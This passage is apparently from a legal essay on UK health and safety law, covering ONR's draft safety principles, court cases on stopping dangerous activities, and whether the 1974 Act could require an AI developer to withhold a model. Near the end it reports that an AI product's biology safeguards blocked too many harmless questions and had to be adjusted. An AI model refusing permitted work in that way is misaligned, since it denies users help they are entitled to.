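ONR began revising its own guidance without waiting for the panel. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR consulted on new safety assessment principles from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (ONR, 2026), keeps HSE's individual risk limits of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and keeps the Basic Safety Levels as the boundary of the unacceptable region.

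For large accidents, the draft is much stricter than HSE's general figure. Under the draft, a site's total risk of accidents whose radiation would kill 100 or more people should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE's figure for an accident that kills 50 or more is 1 in 5,000 a year. The two are not directly comparable, because ONR includes people who would die much later, over a wide area.

ONR now calls the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level". Its old name, the Basic Safety Objective, sounded like something operators had to achieve, and ONR says that the new level is neither a target nor an objective. Below it, inspectors should check that the operator's estimate of the risk is credible, and should not press for further improvements. This answers part of the Taskforce's criticism, though the operator's legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies below that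 level.

The draft repeats the 2024 policy's conditions for continuing an activity above a Basic Safety Level. If an operator does not meet them, inspectors should consider action to shut down the facility, or to prohibit or curtail the activity. Where the risk has to rise for a limited period, as it can during decommissioning, ONR warns inspectors to be wary of operators who keep extending the period because they have not finished the work.

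In the draft, ONR tells inspectors that the framework "has no legal status" and does not in itself give them a basis for recommending particular actions. It shows them where to focus and where to consider enforcement. One of the draft's fundamental principles says, in substance, that individuals "must" not bear an unacceptable risk of harm, and ONR says it uses "must" to reflect legal and international obligations. But the legal limits it cites for that principle are the radiation dose limits, which are binding because they are in regulations.

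The practical effect may appear first in licensing, where a regulator can stop a nuclear project before it starts. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* predicts that the move towards proportionality will change how ONR assesses applications. Risks that might now stop an application "in its tracks" may in future seem acceptable. If so, some projects that applicants would have had to abandon could go ahead even if HSE's limits and the 1974 Act stay the same.

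## What courts have said about stopping or never starting an activity

HSE and ONR can publish their views on what the 1974 Act requires, but only the courts can decide what it means. The closest decision under the Act concerned zoo keepers who went into enclosures with tigers. It favours the narrow reading, that the Act governs how people work and not which work they may do. In negligence, the civil law of carelessness, the House of Lords accepted that an employer may have to close a factory if the danger is grave enough, but found no such duty in the case before it. Several of the best-known statements about stopping an activity were remarks that the court did not need to reach its decision. Such remarks can guide later courts, but only a decision and the reasoning needed to reach it can bind them.

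### Keepers and tigers at Howletts

A tiger called Balkash killed a keeper, Mr Smith, at Howletts zoo in Kent, where a tigress had killed two other keepers in 1980. The owner, John Aspinall, at first banned keepers from the tiger cages, then decided to let back in only those who had known the tigers from birth. The Independent reported that Canterbury City Council used the 1974 Act to forbid this. Aspinall appealed to an industrial tribunal and threatened to close his zoos to the public. A majority of the tribunal found for him, according to The Independent.

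The dispute reached the High Court in 1996. The digest *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates* records that a code of practice required keepers to stay out of the enclosure. The court accepted that an employer must normally fence a dangerous machine. But it thought a particular task could make a dangerous activity necessary, and that the activity might then have "a legitimacy which justifies it". In the court's view, the Act was not meant to control "what work could or could not be performed".

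The court seems to have used this reasoning to reach its result, so it is more than a passing remark. The reasoning also supports the narrow reading where the textual argument for it was weakest, because *Howletts* concerned the section 2 duty to employees, which does not mention conducting an undertaking.

There are reasons to be cautious about relying on this decision. A High Court decision does not bind the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. The business was also never really at stake, despite what Aspinall threatened, because a zoo can feed and display tigers from outside the cage. The court protected one way of keeping tigers by treating it as the work itself. On that approach, if an inspector objected to a window-cleaning firm cleaning one dangerous pane, the firm could reply that cleaning that pane was its work. The word "legitimacy" may limit this approach, since a court that asks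 whether an activity is legitimate could presumably find that some activities are not.

The zoo did have to accept conditions, at least for a time. At first, at least two keepers had to be in a cage together. The Independent reported that Aspinall called this "unworkable" and that the tribunal later changed the terms at his request. So the tribunal changed even a rule about how the work was done when it interfered too much with what the zoo wanted to do.

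### Mine roofs, playground steps and a dumper truck

Other judges have assumed without discussion that the activity would continue. *Coltness* (1938) concerned an unguarded machine in a mine. According to *Health and Safety* (2018), a digest of older cases, Lord Macmillan said that keeping everyone away from a machine would of course prevent injuries, but that employees had to reach machines to mend them. He did not ask what it would have cost the mine to do without the machine.

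*Marshall v Gotham* (1954) concerned a death in a gypsum mine, where part of the roof fell because of a "slickenside", a smooth, polished break in the rock that is hard to detect. Regulations from 1938 required the owner to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The company tested the roof by tapping it but did not prop it. The House of Lords found for the company, because such falls were very rare and props would have been costly without giving complete protection. The catchwords in ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), the official law report, list tapping, the lack of props and the practicability of precautions, but not leaving the gypsum in the ground. As in *Edwards*, the argument was about supporting a roof under which men would go on working.

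The courts read this kind of duty as a weighing of risk against sacrifice, which requires less of the owner when the risk is small. They could instead have required every support that engineering allowed, however small the danger seemed beforehand, up to the point where the mine became physically or economically impossible to work. That would have been very demanding, but it would have guaranteed that the duty could never force the mine to close. Supporters of the broad reading can fairly point out that the weighing contains no such limit.

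There must be a real risk before any weighing begins. In *R v Porter* (2008), a three-year-old boy hurt himself jumping from some steps in a school playground, then caught MRSA in hospital and died of it. HSE ordered the school to install a gate at the steps and warned of closure if it did not, Personnel Today reported. The headmaster was later convicted under section 3 but won his appeal. The prosecution had to prove a real risk and not a "fanciful or hypothetical" one, according to Estates Gazette. The Court of Appeal saw nothing wrong with how the steps were built. It also noted that the school's two playgrounds had many other places from which a child might jump, and that none had caused any problem, according to the digest *Regina v Porter*.

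The threat to close the school shows what an inspector can do to an employer who refuses a precaution, but not that closure was itself a precaution. Because there was no real risk, the headmaster had nothing to justify, and the Court of Appeal did not have to consider whether small children should play near steps at all. New Law Journal's *R v Porter* (2008) adds that the fact that an accident was unavoidable is relevant mainly to whether any measures were reasonably practicable, and less to whether there was a risk.

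A few months later, the House of Lords took a similar view of risk in *Chargot*, the leading case on what the prosecution must prove. A dumper truck had tipped over and killed its driver. Lord Hope said that the Act was directed at material risks, "which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". His remarks give some support to both views on whether an employer can be required to give up an activity. "Take steps to guard against" suggests taking precautions while the work continues, but Lord Hope also described the duties as duties to achieve a result, which an employer would achieve by no longer moving earth. The Lords did not have to choose between these views because the appeal was about proof, not whether the firms should have been moving earth.

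### Why prosecutors seldom need to argue for stopping

None of the convictions described here rested on a finding that the defendant should have given up the activity. A Sumatran tiger killed Sarah McClay, an employee of South Lakes Safari Zoo in Cumbria, in May 2013. The court fined the zoo £297,500, partly for a second accident in which an employee fell from a ladder. CMS's *Zoo fined 297 500 for safety failings* reports that the tiger got out through an open door whose self-locking mechanism had failed because of a defective bolt. Given that fault, the prosecution did not need to argue that nobody should keep tigers.

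The White Lion Hotel in Worcestershire is a more ordinary example. In July 2015, a wedding guest, Christopher James, sat on the sill of a second-floor window at night and fell to his death. The sill was 46 centimetres above the floor, and the modern standard is at least 80. The partners who ran the hotel pleaded guilty under section 3 and were fined £34,000. Restrictors to stop the windows from opening fully cost £7 or £8 each, and the hotel fitted them after receiving a prohibition notice. Lady Justice Davies (2021) gives these facts in *The White Lion Hotel (A Partnership) v James*, her judgment on the widow's civil claim.

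A lack of convictions for simply carrying on an activity would be weak evidence that the Act permits it. Most dangerous businesses have neglected some cheap precaution by the time somebody dies, and prosecutors nearly always have a better case if they base the charge on that failure. If a hotel did not fit an £8 window restrictor, for example, the prosecutor has no reason to argue that it should have stopped letting the room.

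### How far a negligence case is evidence about the Act

Judges have discussed stopping an activity much more openly in negligence cases, where an injured person sues for compensation. Section 47 of the 1974 Act prevents anyone from suing for a breach of the general duties, and since October 2013 employees have generally been unable to sue for breaches of safety regulations either. The claimant must therefore usually prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

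Civil and criminal safety law overlap. In the *White Lion* case, the trial judge thought that a defendant convicted under section 3 was automatically liable to the person injured, unless the defendant could show the conviction was wrong. The Court of Appeal disagreed because of section 47. But Davies accepted that the civil and criminal tests were "in key respects the same" on those facts, and thought it important that they be consistent. The widow kept her damages, reduced by 60% for her husband's own carelessness.

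Negligence claims and prosecutions still differ in who has to prove what, which affects what can be inferred from one to the other. In negligence, the claimant has to show that a careful employer would have stopped the activity, whereas in a prosecution section 40 requires the employer to show that stopping would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a court decided in a negligence claim that a careful employer would have stopped, that employer could hardly persuade a criminal court that stopping was unreasonable. The only defence left would be that the Act never requires an employer to stop an activity. If the claimant failed on this point, that would prove much less, because the same evidence may be too weak for a claimant to show that stopping was reasonable and too weak for an employer to show that it was not.

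### *Latimer v AEC* and the flooded factory

On 31 August 1950, an exceptional storm flooded AEC's works at Southall, which covered 15 acres and employed about 4,000 people. The water mixed with an oily cooling liquid from channels under the floor and left a slippery film as it drained. The company set 40 men to clean up, kept volunteers on between shifts and spread its whole stock of sawdust, about three tons, but could not cover everything. The night shift came on as usual. Latimer, a machine operator, was trying to lift a heavy barrel on to a trolley when he slipped and the barrel crushed his ankle.

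The trial judge, Mr Justice Pilcher, rejected every complaint Latimer had made. He accepted that the company had done all it could to the floor, but held that it should then have shut the works, or at least the dangerous part. He awarded Latimer £550. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal in 1953.

The Lords took seriously the question of whether the factory should have closed. Lord Tucker did not question that "such a drastic step may be required" of a prudent employer if the peril was grave enough, and called it a matter of degree. In his view, the only question was whether the floor was so slippery that, with no remedy available, a reasonably prudent employer would have closed the factory. Lord Reid agreed with him entirely on this part of the case. Lord Oaksey went further. He doubted whether the trial judge should be reversed, and thought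 that if a jury had found the company negligent on these facts, an appeal court could not properly have overturned the verdict.

Latimer lost mainly because he lacked evidence that the works should have closed. His lawyers had never pleaded the point, no witness had suggested it, and it first came up during the company's closing speech. Lord Porter wanted to know how serious it would have been to send the night shift home, how important the work was and whether the company could have closed only part of the site, but nobody had given the court this information. There was also no sign that anyone else had slipped. Lord Asquith, who had devised the gross disproportion test in *Edwards* four years earlier, thought the risk "too small to justify, let alone require, closing down".

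The Lords decided only that AEC was not negligent in staying open, and their remarks about graver dangers were not necessary to that decision. But Lord Tucker's test was whether the employer should have closed, and a later court hearing a negligence claim would find it difficult to treat that question as improper.

The stoppage in *Latimer* would have lasted a night or so, until the floor was clean, and AEC would then have gone back to making vehicles. A supporter of the narrow reading can therefore accept everything Lord Tucker said, since sending a shift home is one way of conducting a business. The case gives the broad reading some support because the Lords treated spreading sawdust and stopping work as precautions that differed only in cost, but they were not considering an employer whose floor could never be made safe.

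The missing evidence would have had a different effect in a prosecution under the 1974 Act. If the jury had accepted that the oily floor was a material risk, and the judge had ruled that suspending the shift was something "more" that AEC could have done, AEC would have had to show what the stoppage would have cost. If it had produced no such evidence, as in the real trial, it might well have been convicted.

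Latimer also relied on the Factories Act 1937, which required employers to keep floors "properly maintained". This duty had no exception for cost. The Lords avoided a harsh result by deciding that it covered the floor itself, not a temporary film of oil on it. Two years later, in *Summers v Frost*, they applied an absolute duty to a grindstone even though compliance might make the machine unusable. When a duty takes no account of cost, an employer's best defence may be that the duty does not cover the danger.

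### Cricket balls and the right to keep playing

Lord Reid made a blunter remark in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), two years before *Latimer*. A batsman in Manchester hit a ball out of the ground and it struck Miss Stone in the road outside her house, about 100 yards from the wicket. Players had hit the ball out of the ground only about six times in some thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it.

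Lord Reid said that he would consider how likely a ball was to hit somebody and how badly it might hurt them, but not how difficult it would be to prevent this. If cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". Taken literally, this goes further than the broad reading of the Act, under which the club could at least argue that losing its ground was a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. Lord Reid's approach would make that loss irrelevant once the risk was substantial, much as HSE disregards the benefits of an activity whose risk is in the unacceptable region.

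However, Lord Reid's remark did not affect the result, because the risk was not substantial. It also concerned only one ground. The club could have looked for a larger field, so he was not telling anyone to give up cricket. Nor did he hold to the principle. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), about a fire caused by oil spilled in Sydney Harbour, he said for the Privy Council that a reasonable person would weigh a small risk against the difficulty of eliminating it. That case does not strictly contradict his remark, which was about substantial risks. But it made the burden of precautions relevant again, and most later judges have weighed it too.

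In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), the Court of Appeal considered a village cricket ground in County Durham where the risk was substantial, with several balls a season landing in the gardens of new houses next to the pitch. A majority of the judges found the club liable in negligence and nuisance, but a different majority refused to order it to stop playing. The club had to pay for the harm but could carry on, so at least in civil law, being at fault for playing cricket somewhere evidently does not always mean having to stop. The 1974 Act offers no equivalent, because paying a fine does not entitle an employer to continue, and an employer who goes on breaking the duty commits a further offence.

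### A worker who wants to stay

An employer can sometimes protect a particular worker only by taking the job away. In *Withers v Perry Chain* (1961), a woman developed dermatitis from grease at work. Her employer gave her the driest job it had, but the dermatitis returned, and she sued, arguing that it should not have let her do the work at all. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because it did not think an employer had to dismiss an adult to protect her from a slight risk that she knew about and was willing to run.

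Even so, an employer cannot leave workers to look after themselves. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1953), a window cleaner fell when a sash closed unexpectedly and he lost his handhold. The employer argued that its men were skilled and knew the dangers. The House of Lords held that the employer had to devise a safe system, give instructions and supply any equipment needed, so a worker's consent did not excuse it from finding a safer way to clean windows. In *Withers*, by contrast, the employer had already found the safest work it could offer, and the only remaining option was dismissal.

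The rule in *Withers* also depends on the degree of danger. In *Coxall v Goodyear* (2002), an employee prone to asthma wanted to keep working with paint. The company's doctor advised against it, but the managers failed to act on the advice. The Court of Appeal found the company liable. It thought *Withers* was still good law, but said the danger would sometimes be so great that an employer would have to dismiss a worker who wished to stay.

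Both cases are about who does a job, and in both the factory could have carried on with somebody else. But they suggest that the argument from choice is strongest when the person at risk made the choice. Neighbours of a chemical plant have not chosen its risks, so the plant's owner can draw very little support from *Withers*.

### The lake in *Tomlinson*

*Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003) contains the fullest discussion of what is lost when an owner has to stop people doing something. John Tomlinson, aged 18, dived from a standing position in the shallows of a lake in a public park in Cheshire, hit his head on the sandy bottom and broke his neck. Many visitors ignored the council's notices forbidding swimming. The council had planned to cover the beaches with soil and plants to keep people away, but had delayed because it had other uses for the money. The work would have cost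 about £5,000, which one Court of Appeal judge considered reasonable.

The House of Lords found for the council. Tomlinson became a trespasser when he went swimming, so his claim fell under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984. A majority held that his injury came from his own misjudged dive, not from the state of the lake. Even if there had been a relevant danger, the council could not reasonably have been expected to protect him from it.

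Lord Hoffmann then considered what the council would have owed a lawful visitor, weighing the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the cost of prevention and the "social value of the activity which gives rise to the risk". Destroying the beaches would have cost little money. The greater loss would have been to the families who paddled and sunbathed there in perfect safety, and he thought it unjust to take this away from them to protect people who ignored obvious dangers. ONR would not count such a loss in a nuclear operator's favour.

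Later judges have used the same reasoning when a precaution might have meant closing a public facility. In *Cook v Swansea City Council* (2017), a woman slipped on ice in an unstaffed car park. Lord Justice Hamblen thought that if the council had to grit every such car park after each report of ice, it would probably close them all in bad weather, which would considerably inconvenience residents and visitors. He counted this against a duty to grit. In *Edwards v Sutton* (2016), a man fell from an ornamental footbridge. Lord Justice McCombe asked whether councils had to close bridges with low sides, or add guard rails or warnings, and answered "a clear 'no'".

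In the *White Lion* case, the hotel argued that under *Tomlinson*, adults who choose to run an obvious risk can never recover damages. Davies rejected this. She said Lord Hoffmann's remarks about lawful visitors were not needed for the decision in that case, and read them as treating an obvious danger as one factor among several. The hotel could show no drawback to restricting the bottom half of the window, because guests could still open the top half.

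*Tomlinson* is of limited use to most businesses for another reason. Lord Hoffmann made an exception for people who have no genuine choice, such as employees whose work requires them to take the risk. He valued the visitor's freedom to swim, and a factory owner cannot easily rely on that freedom to justify exposing other people to danger.

### The Compensation Act 2006

Parliament put part of this reasoning into section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, after complaints that fear of being sued was ending school trips and similar activities. A court deciding a claim in negligence or breach of statutory duty may consider whether a precaution might "prevent a desirable activity from being undertaken at all", limit its extent or the way people do it, or discourage people from helping with it.

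Under the section, a court "may" consider these effects but does not have to. Judges have generally treated it as restating what *Tomlinson* had already decided. The section does not define "desirable" or set how much weight a court should give to the loss of an activity. It applies to civil claims in England and Wales, so an employer on trial under the 1974 Act cannot rely on it directly.

Its wording is still relevant to the two readings, because Parliament would have had no reason to mention precautions that prevent an activity altogether if the law of negligence could never require them. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce has proposed a factor about desirable activities that uses nearly the same words and would bring this approach into the criminal law.

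### Carrying *Tomlinson* into section 3 at Hampstead Heath

A judge had already moved towards this position. People had swum in the ponds on Hampstead Heath since the mid-nineteenth century, and a winter swimming club wanted its members to be able to swim in the mixed pond when no lifeguard was on duty. The Corporation of London, which ran the heath, refused in July 2004. Estates Gazette (2005) reported that, according to the club, the Corporation refused because a barrister, Timothy Straker QC, had advised that HSE might prosecute if there was an accident. The club asked the High Court to review the refusal.

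Mr Justice Stanley Burnton found that the Corporation had misunderstood the law. The digest *Hampstead Heath Winter Swimming Club and Another v Corporation of London* records that if adults who knew the risks chose to swim without a lifeguard, the risks came from their choice and not from the Corporation's permission. The Corporation had therefore not exposed them to those risks by the conduct of its undertaking, and could not be convicted under section 3 for letting them swim. The judge thought it would be anomalous if the criminal law took away the freedom that the House of Lords had just upheld in *Tomlinson*.

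Unlike the other cases, this one reached court before anybody had been hurt and before the club's scheme had started. The judge decided that section 3 did not oblige the Corporation, which had an existing undertaking, to refuse a new and riskier activity. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a decision about never starting an activity. But he did not hold that section 3 can never require an employer to refuse one, only that these particular risks were the swimmers' own. That reasoning would not have applied if the Corporation had wanted to allow powerboats among the swimmers.

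The judge also held that the section 3 requirement was subject to the same considerations as in *Tomlinson*, including the social value of the activity. Davies later agreed that this was the right approach in that context. The approach fits poorly with *Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories* (1990), in which, according to a digest, the House of Lords said the relevant factors were the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventive measures. It is also hard to reconcile with ONR's view that only the duty holder's own sacrifice counts. A power company facing prosecution could try to use the *Hampstead Heath* decision to argue that its customers' need for electricity should count. The prosecution would reply that the judge was concerned with people who chose a risk for their own pleasure, and he did limit his approach to "the present factual context".

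### Shavell's distinction between care and activity

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell offered an explanation in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) for why courts so rarely ask whether an activity should have happened. Accidents depend on both how carefully people act and how much they do. A driver, for example, can reduce the risk by slowing down or by driving fewer miles. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care pays nothing for any accident that still happens, and so has no financial reason to consider those accidents when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability, people pay for all the harm they cause, so the driver has a financial reason to slow down and to drive less.

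Suppose a firm's first firework display of the year earns £1,000, and each later display earns £200 less than the one before. Proper care costs £100 per display, but sparks from each display still do an average of £350 of damage to strangers' property.

| Display | Earnings | Cost of care | Cost of care plus expected damage | Held under negligence? | Held under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
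| First | £1,000 | £100 | £450 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | £800 | £100 | £450 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | £600 | £100 | £450 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | £400 | £100 | £450 | Yes | No |
| Fifth | £200 | £100 | £450 | Yes | No |

The fourth and fifth displays together earn £600 and cost £900 once the damage is included, but under negligence the firm holds them because it pays only for care. A court could in theory prevent this by ruling that holding the fourth display was itself negligent. Shavell thought courts would seldom do so because they rarely have the information about the firm's earnings and alternatives needed to work out how many displays were worth holding. He also thought strict liability was imperfect, because victims who always receive full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure.

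Most of the cases fit his account. The dispute in *Marshall* was about props, not about how much gypsum the company should dig. No judge in *Bolton* asked whether the club should play ten matches a year instead of thirty. *Latimer* looks like an exception because the Lords were willing to ask whether the factory should have opened that night, but none of them asked how many night shifts AEC should run in a normal year. A single night on a wet floor is much easier to judge than a firm's whole output, because a court can compare the danger that evening with the cost of sending people home, though Lord Porter complained that he lacked the information to do so.

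Whether something counts as care or activity is also partly a matter of choice. If a court requires a factory to close while its floor is oily, closing becomes part of proper care, and the activity becomes "making vehicles on a dry floor". In *Howletts*, by contrast, the court described going in with the tigers as the work itself and left only the details to be regulated. The distinction between care and activity therefore has the same weakness as HSE's "essence" of a business, because both depend heavily on who describes the work.

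On the narrow reading, the 1974 Act leaves the same gap as negligence. Once an employer has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, it can ignore the remaining danger when deciding how much of the activity to do, or whether to do it at all. The broad reading would fill the gap but may go too far. The small plant in the earlier example made £50,000 a year and imposed a risk worth £10,000. If its owner had to pay for that risk, the plant would still make £40,000 and stay open, and on those figures Shavell would not object. On the broad reading, with a factor of ten, it would have to close, because closing would cost the owner less than ten times the value of the risk. Shavell's argument supports making such owners pay for the risk much more strongly than it supports making them stop.

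### The question these cases leave open

The cases carry different weight, and most of what judges have said about stopping was not needed for the result.

| Case | What the court decided | What it said in passing | What it did not have to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Howletts* (section 2) | Keepers could go in with the tigers | Little, as its view that the Act controls only the manner of work seems to have been part of its reasoning | A business with no safe way to operate |
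| *Hampstead Heath* (section 3) | The owner need not refuse adults who knowingly choose to swim | The value of an activity matters under section 3, at least on similar facts | People who have not chosen the risk |
| *Chargot* (sections 2 and 3) | The prosecution need only prove that the required result was not achieved | The Act concerns material risks | Whether stopping is a way to achieve the result |
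| *Latimer* (negligence) | AEC could stay open | A graver danger might require closure | Permanent closure |
| *Bolton* (negligence) | The club could ignore a tiny risk | Nobody should play where the risk is substantial | A ground with a substantial risk |
| *Withers* (negligence) | No duty to dismiss a willing worker over a slight risk | Little that bears on closing a business | Danger to outsiders |
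| *Tomlinson* (occupiers' liability) | No duty to protect a trespasser from his own dive | The public's enjoyment counts against closing the beaches | Danger created by a business |

None of these courts dealt with an employer that had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, still exposed its neighbours to a serious risk, and earned little from the activity. In such a case, a trial judge would probably start from *Howletts* and ask only whether the employer could have worked more safely. The prosecution could answer that *Howletts* concerned employees who wanted to be with the tigers, and could rely on *Chargot* and the burden of proof in section 40. An appeal court would be free to accept that answer, but it would have to explain why Parliament had used words about how to conduct businesses to create a power to close them.

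Courts are even less likely to hear an argument that an activity should never have started. Prosecutors usually act after an accident or an inspection, when the business is already running. The Corporation of London got a ruling in advance only because it had refused permission and the swimmers challenged the refusal in court. When a company decides to go ahead with a dangerous new venture, nobody has a similar reason to ask a judge beforehand whether it should.

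## Whether withholding an AI model can be a required safeguard

Each time an AI developer finishes training a model, it must decide whether to start a new activity by releasing it. It can offer the model to everyone, admit only approved customers, block certain uses, or withhold the model from all outside users (non-release). No British court appears to have considered whether the 1974 Act could require non-release, so any answer must come from rules that Parliament and the regulators wrote with mines, factories and reactors in mind. The Act's general duties may already bind some AI developers, but the numerical limits for chemical sites apply to AI only by analogy.

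### Whether the Act covers a frontier developer

Section 3(1) exempts no industry, so it can apply to "frontier" developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. A company that employs people in Britain and sells access to a model has an undertaking, and selling access is clearly part of conducting it.

An employer can break section 3 by providing a tool that somebody else uses. In *R v Mara* (1987), a cleaning company left its machines at a supermarket between shifts and let the supermarket's staff use them. A machine with a damaged cable electrocuted one of the staff. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the machines there was part of how the company conducted its undertaking. This makes it difficult for an AI developer to rely on the argument that a model harms nobody until somebody uses it.

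That machine was faulty, though, and the main worry about frontier models is that a working model may help someone do harm. A user might ask for help with making a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. The developer would say that the risk came from the criminal's choice, much as the judge in *Hampstead Heath* decided that the risk of swimming came from the swimmers. But the swimmers chose to endanger themselves, while people who catch an engineered disease did not choose that risk. The Act can also cover risks from deliberate crime, since employers already have to protect nurses and shop assistants from violent patients and customers. A court might still find the connection too remote if millions of people use the model and one of them commits an attack months later. This is probably the developer's best argument under section 3.

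The prosecution would also have to prove a material risk to health or safety, so a risk of emptied bank accounts would not count. Developers' own warnings could help the prosecution prove this. On its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic accepts that people could misuse the model's abilities to launch widespread cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and gives this as the reason for its safeguards.

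The Act is also harder to apply to developers based abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a decision there to release a model is conduct in Great Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have theirs in San Francisco, and British criminal law does not normally cover what a company does abroad. A prosecutor could argue that the Act requires a result, as Lord Hope said in *Chargot*, and that the failure to achieve it happens where British residents face the risk. Courts sometimes accept jurisdiction when a substantial part of an offence takes place in Britain. But a company that trained and runs its model in America could reply that its London staff only sell subscriptions, and it is hard to predict who would win.

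### Suppliers of software for use at work

Section 6 of the Act may seem a better fit, because it covers those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, the government said that section 6 applies to AI and machine-learning software. According to the answer, the Act doesn't specify any tests, so suppliers have to develop ones good enough to show that their products are safe.

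Ministers cannot decide what the Act means, and a court might doubt that software on a distant server is an "article". The section covers importers partly so that somebody in Britain is responsible for goods made abroad. But when a British firm sends a query to a computer in Oregon, nobody seems to be importing anything.

Section 6 is also limited to dangers that arise while someone at work is using the article. It could cover a model that gives a refinery operator the wrong valve setting, but would hardly cover one that helps a terrorist at home. The supplier must also make the article safe only so far as is reasonably practicable, a limit the written answer omits. Section 6 therefore adds little to the argument for withholding a model because criminals might misuse it.

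### What HSE has said about AI

HSE considers that the 1974 Act applies whatever technology an employer uses, because the Act sets goals and leaves employers to choose the methods, according to a January statement reported in HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Under that approach, employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including by dealing with cyber threats. HSE also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for the workplace. At a board meeting that month, members heard that the law requires duty holders to manage risks "in their workplaces", including those from AI (HSE, draft minutes, 2026).

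HSE does not discuss members of the public misusing a general-purpose model, or whether a developer should release one. Its stated remit is wide enough to include both, since part of it covers AI that affects HSE's role "to protect people and places". HSE also repeats its central principle that those who create risks are best placed to control them, and a developer creates at least some of the risk. But its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance, pesticide sprayers that use AI to find their targets, and research on how relying on AI affects people's thinking in hazardous industries. These plans give developers no reason to expect inspectors to ask about their next release.

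Local councils, not HSE, enforce the Act in most offices, so a London AI laboratory's inspector might come from the borough's environmental health department, whose officers spend much of their time inspecting restaurants.

### Writers who apply ALARP to AI models

Some writers on AI safety have borrowed ALARP as a method of assessment, without claiming that the 1974 Act binds developers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, suggests that ALARP eases a problem in assessing extreme risks. If releasing a model carries even a negligible chance of destroying humanity, the harm appears infinite, and an ordinary calculation of probability and severity no longer works.

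It is not obvious that ALARP requires a developer to withhold a model that might cause a catastrophe. If the harm were infinite, removing even a one in a trillion chance of it would be worth an infinite amount, and no sacrifice could be grossly disproportionate. The developer would then have to withhold any model with the slightest chance of causing such a disaster. An assessor can avoid this result by giving the catastrophe a finite value or by treating very small probabilities as too fanciful to count. ALARP does not supply the value or the cut-off, and the assessor needs one of them before weighing the risk against the sacrifice.

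*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) concerns a different decision, whether an engineering firm should introduce a complex model, such as a neural network, into safety-critical work. The assessor compares the model with other approaches and asks whether its benefits justify its risks. The firm can therefore decide not to use the model, an option seldom open under HSE's design guidance. But a firm that rejects a model can return to its usual method and lose fairly little, whereas a developer that withholds one may have only last year's model to sell.

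### Four descriptions of a developer's purpose

On the narrow reading, the Act governs how a developer conducts its business, so the purpose of that business matters a great deal. HSE's old guidance also made purpose important by protecting designs that a business needed for its "very essence or ethos". A developer could describe its purpose in at least four ways. The narrowest is publishing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

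| The developer's purpose | Safer ways to achieve it | What a duty to withhold this model would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Running an AI business | Sell an older model or a specialised tool | The business continues with other products, so even the narrow reading could allow such a duty |
| Offering a general-purpose model | Offer an older model, or this one with some uses blocked | The developer can still achieve its purpose if customers accept the alternative |
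| Releasing this model | Block dangerous uses, monitor users or start with approved customers | Withholding defeats the purpose, so on the narrow reading the developer owes only the safeguards |
| Publishing this model's weights | Very few, because users can strip out safeguards | Even access through the developer's own servers defeats the purpose |

Developers replace their models quickly, which counts against describing the purpose of their business as releasing one particular model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 by November. "Offering a general-purpose model" seems a more natural description, and under it, withholding one model is closer to dropping a product than to closing the business.

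The developer would answer that customers pay for the most capable model they can get. If so, last year's model is not a substitute for this year's, just as a worktop that stains is not a substitute for one that doesn't. This argument has some force for a company whose rivals have just released something better, but less for a company whose older model still leads the market.

In *Howletts*, the court found "legitimacy" in the methods of a zoo that valued close contact between keepers and tigers. A court would probably be slower to find it in the publication of model weights, even if the publisher claimed that openness was its ethos. The keepers wanted to enter the enclosure and knew it held tigers, but people who might die in an attack carried out with a published model have not agreed to the risk.

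### One underlying model sold as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's November 2026 release is useful evidence on whether a developer has to choose between releasing a model fully and withholding it. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

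When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a less capable model usually answers it. In most of Anthropic's applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. This seems to make little difference to most users. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%. The gap is presumably much larger for someone who tests networks for security flaws all day, which is why such users can apply for Mythos. The safeguards also have other drawbacks. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and it has already had to adjust Fable 5's biology safeguards because they blocked too many harmless questions.

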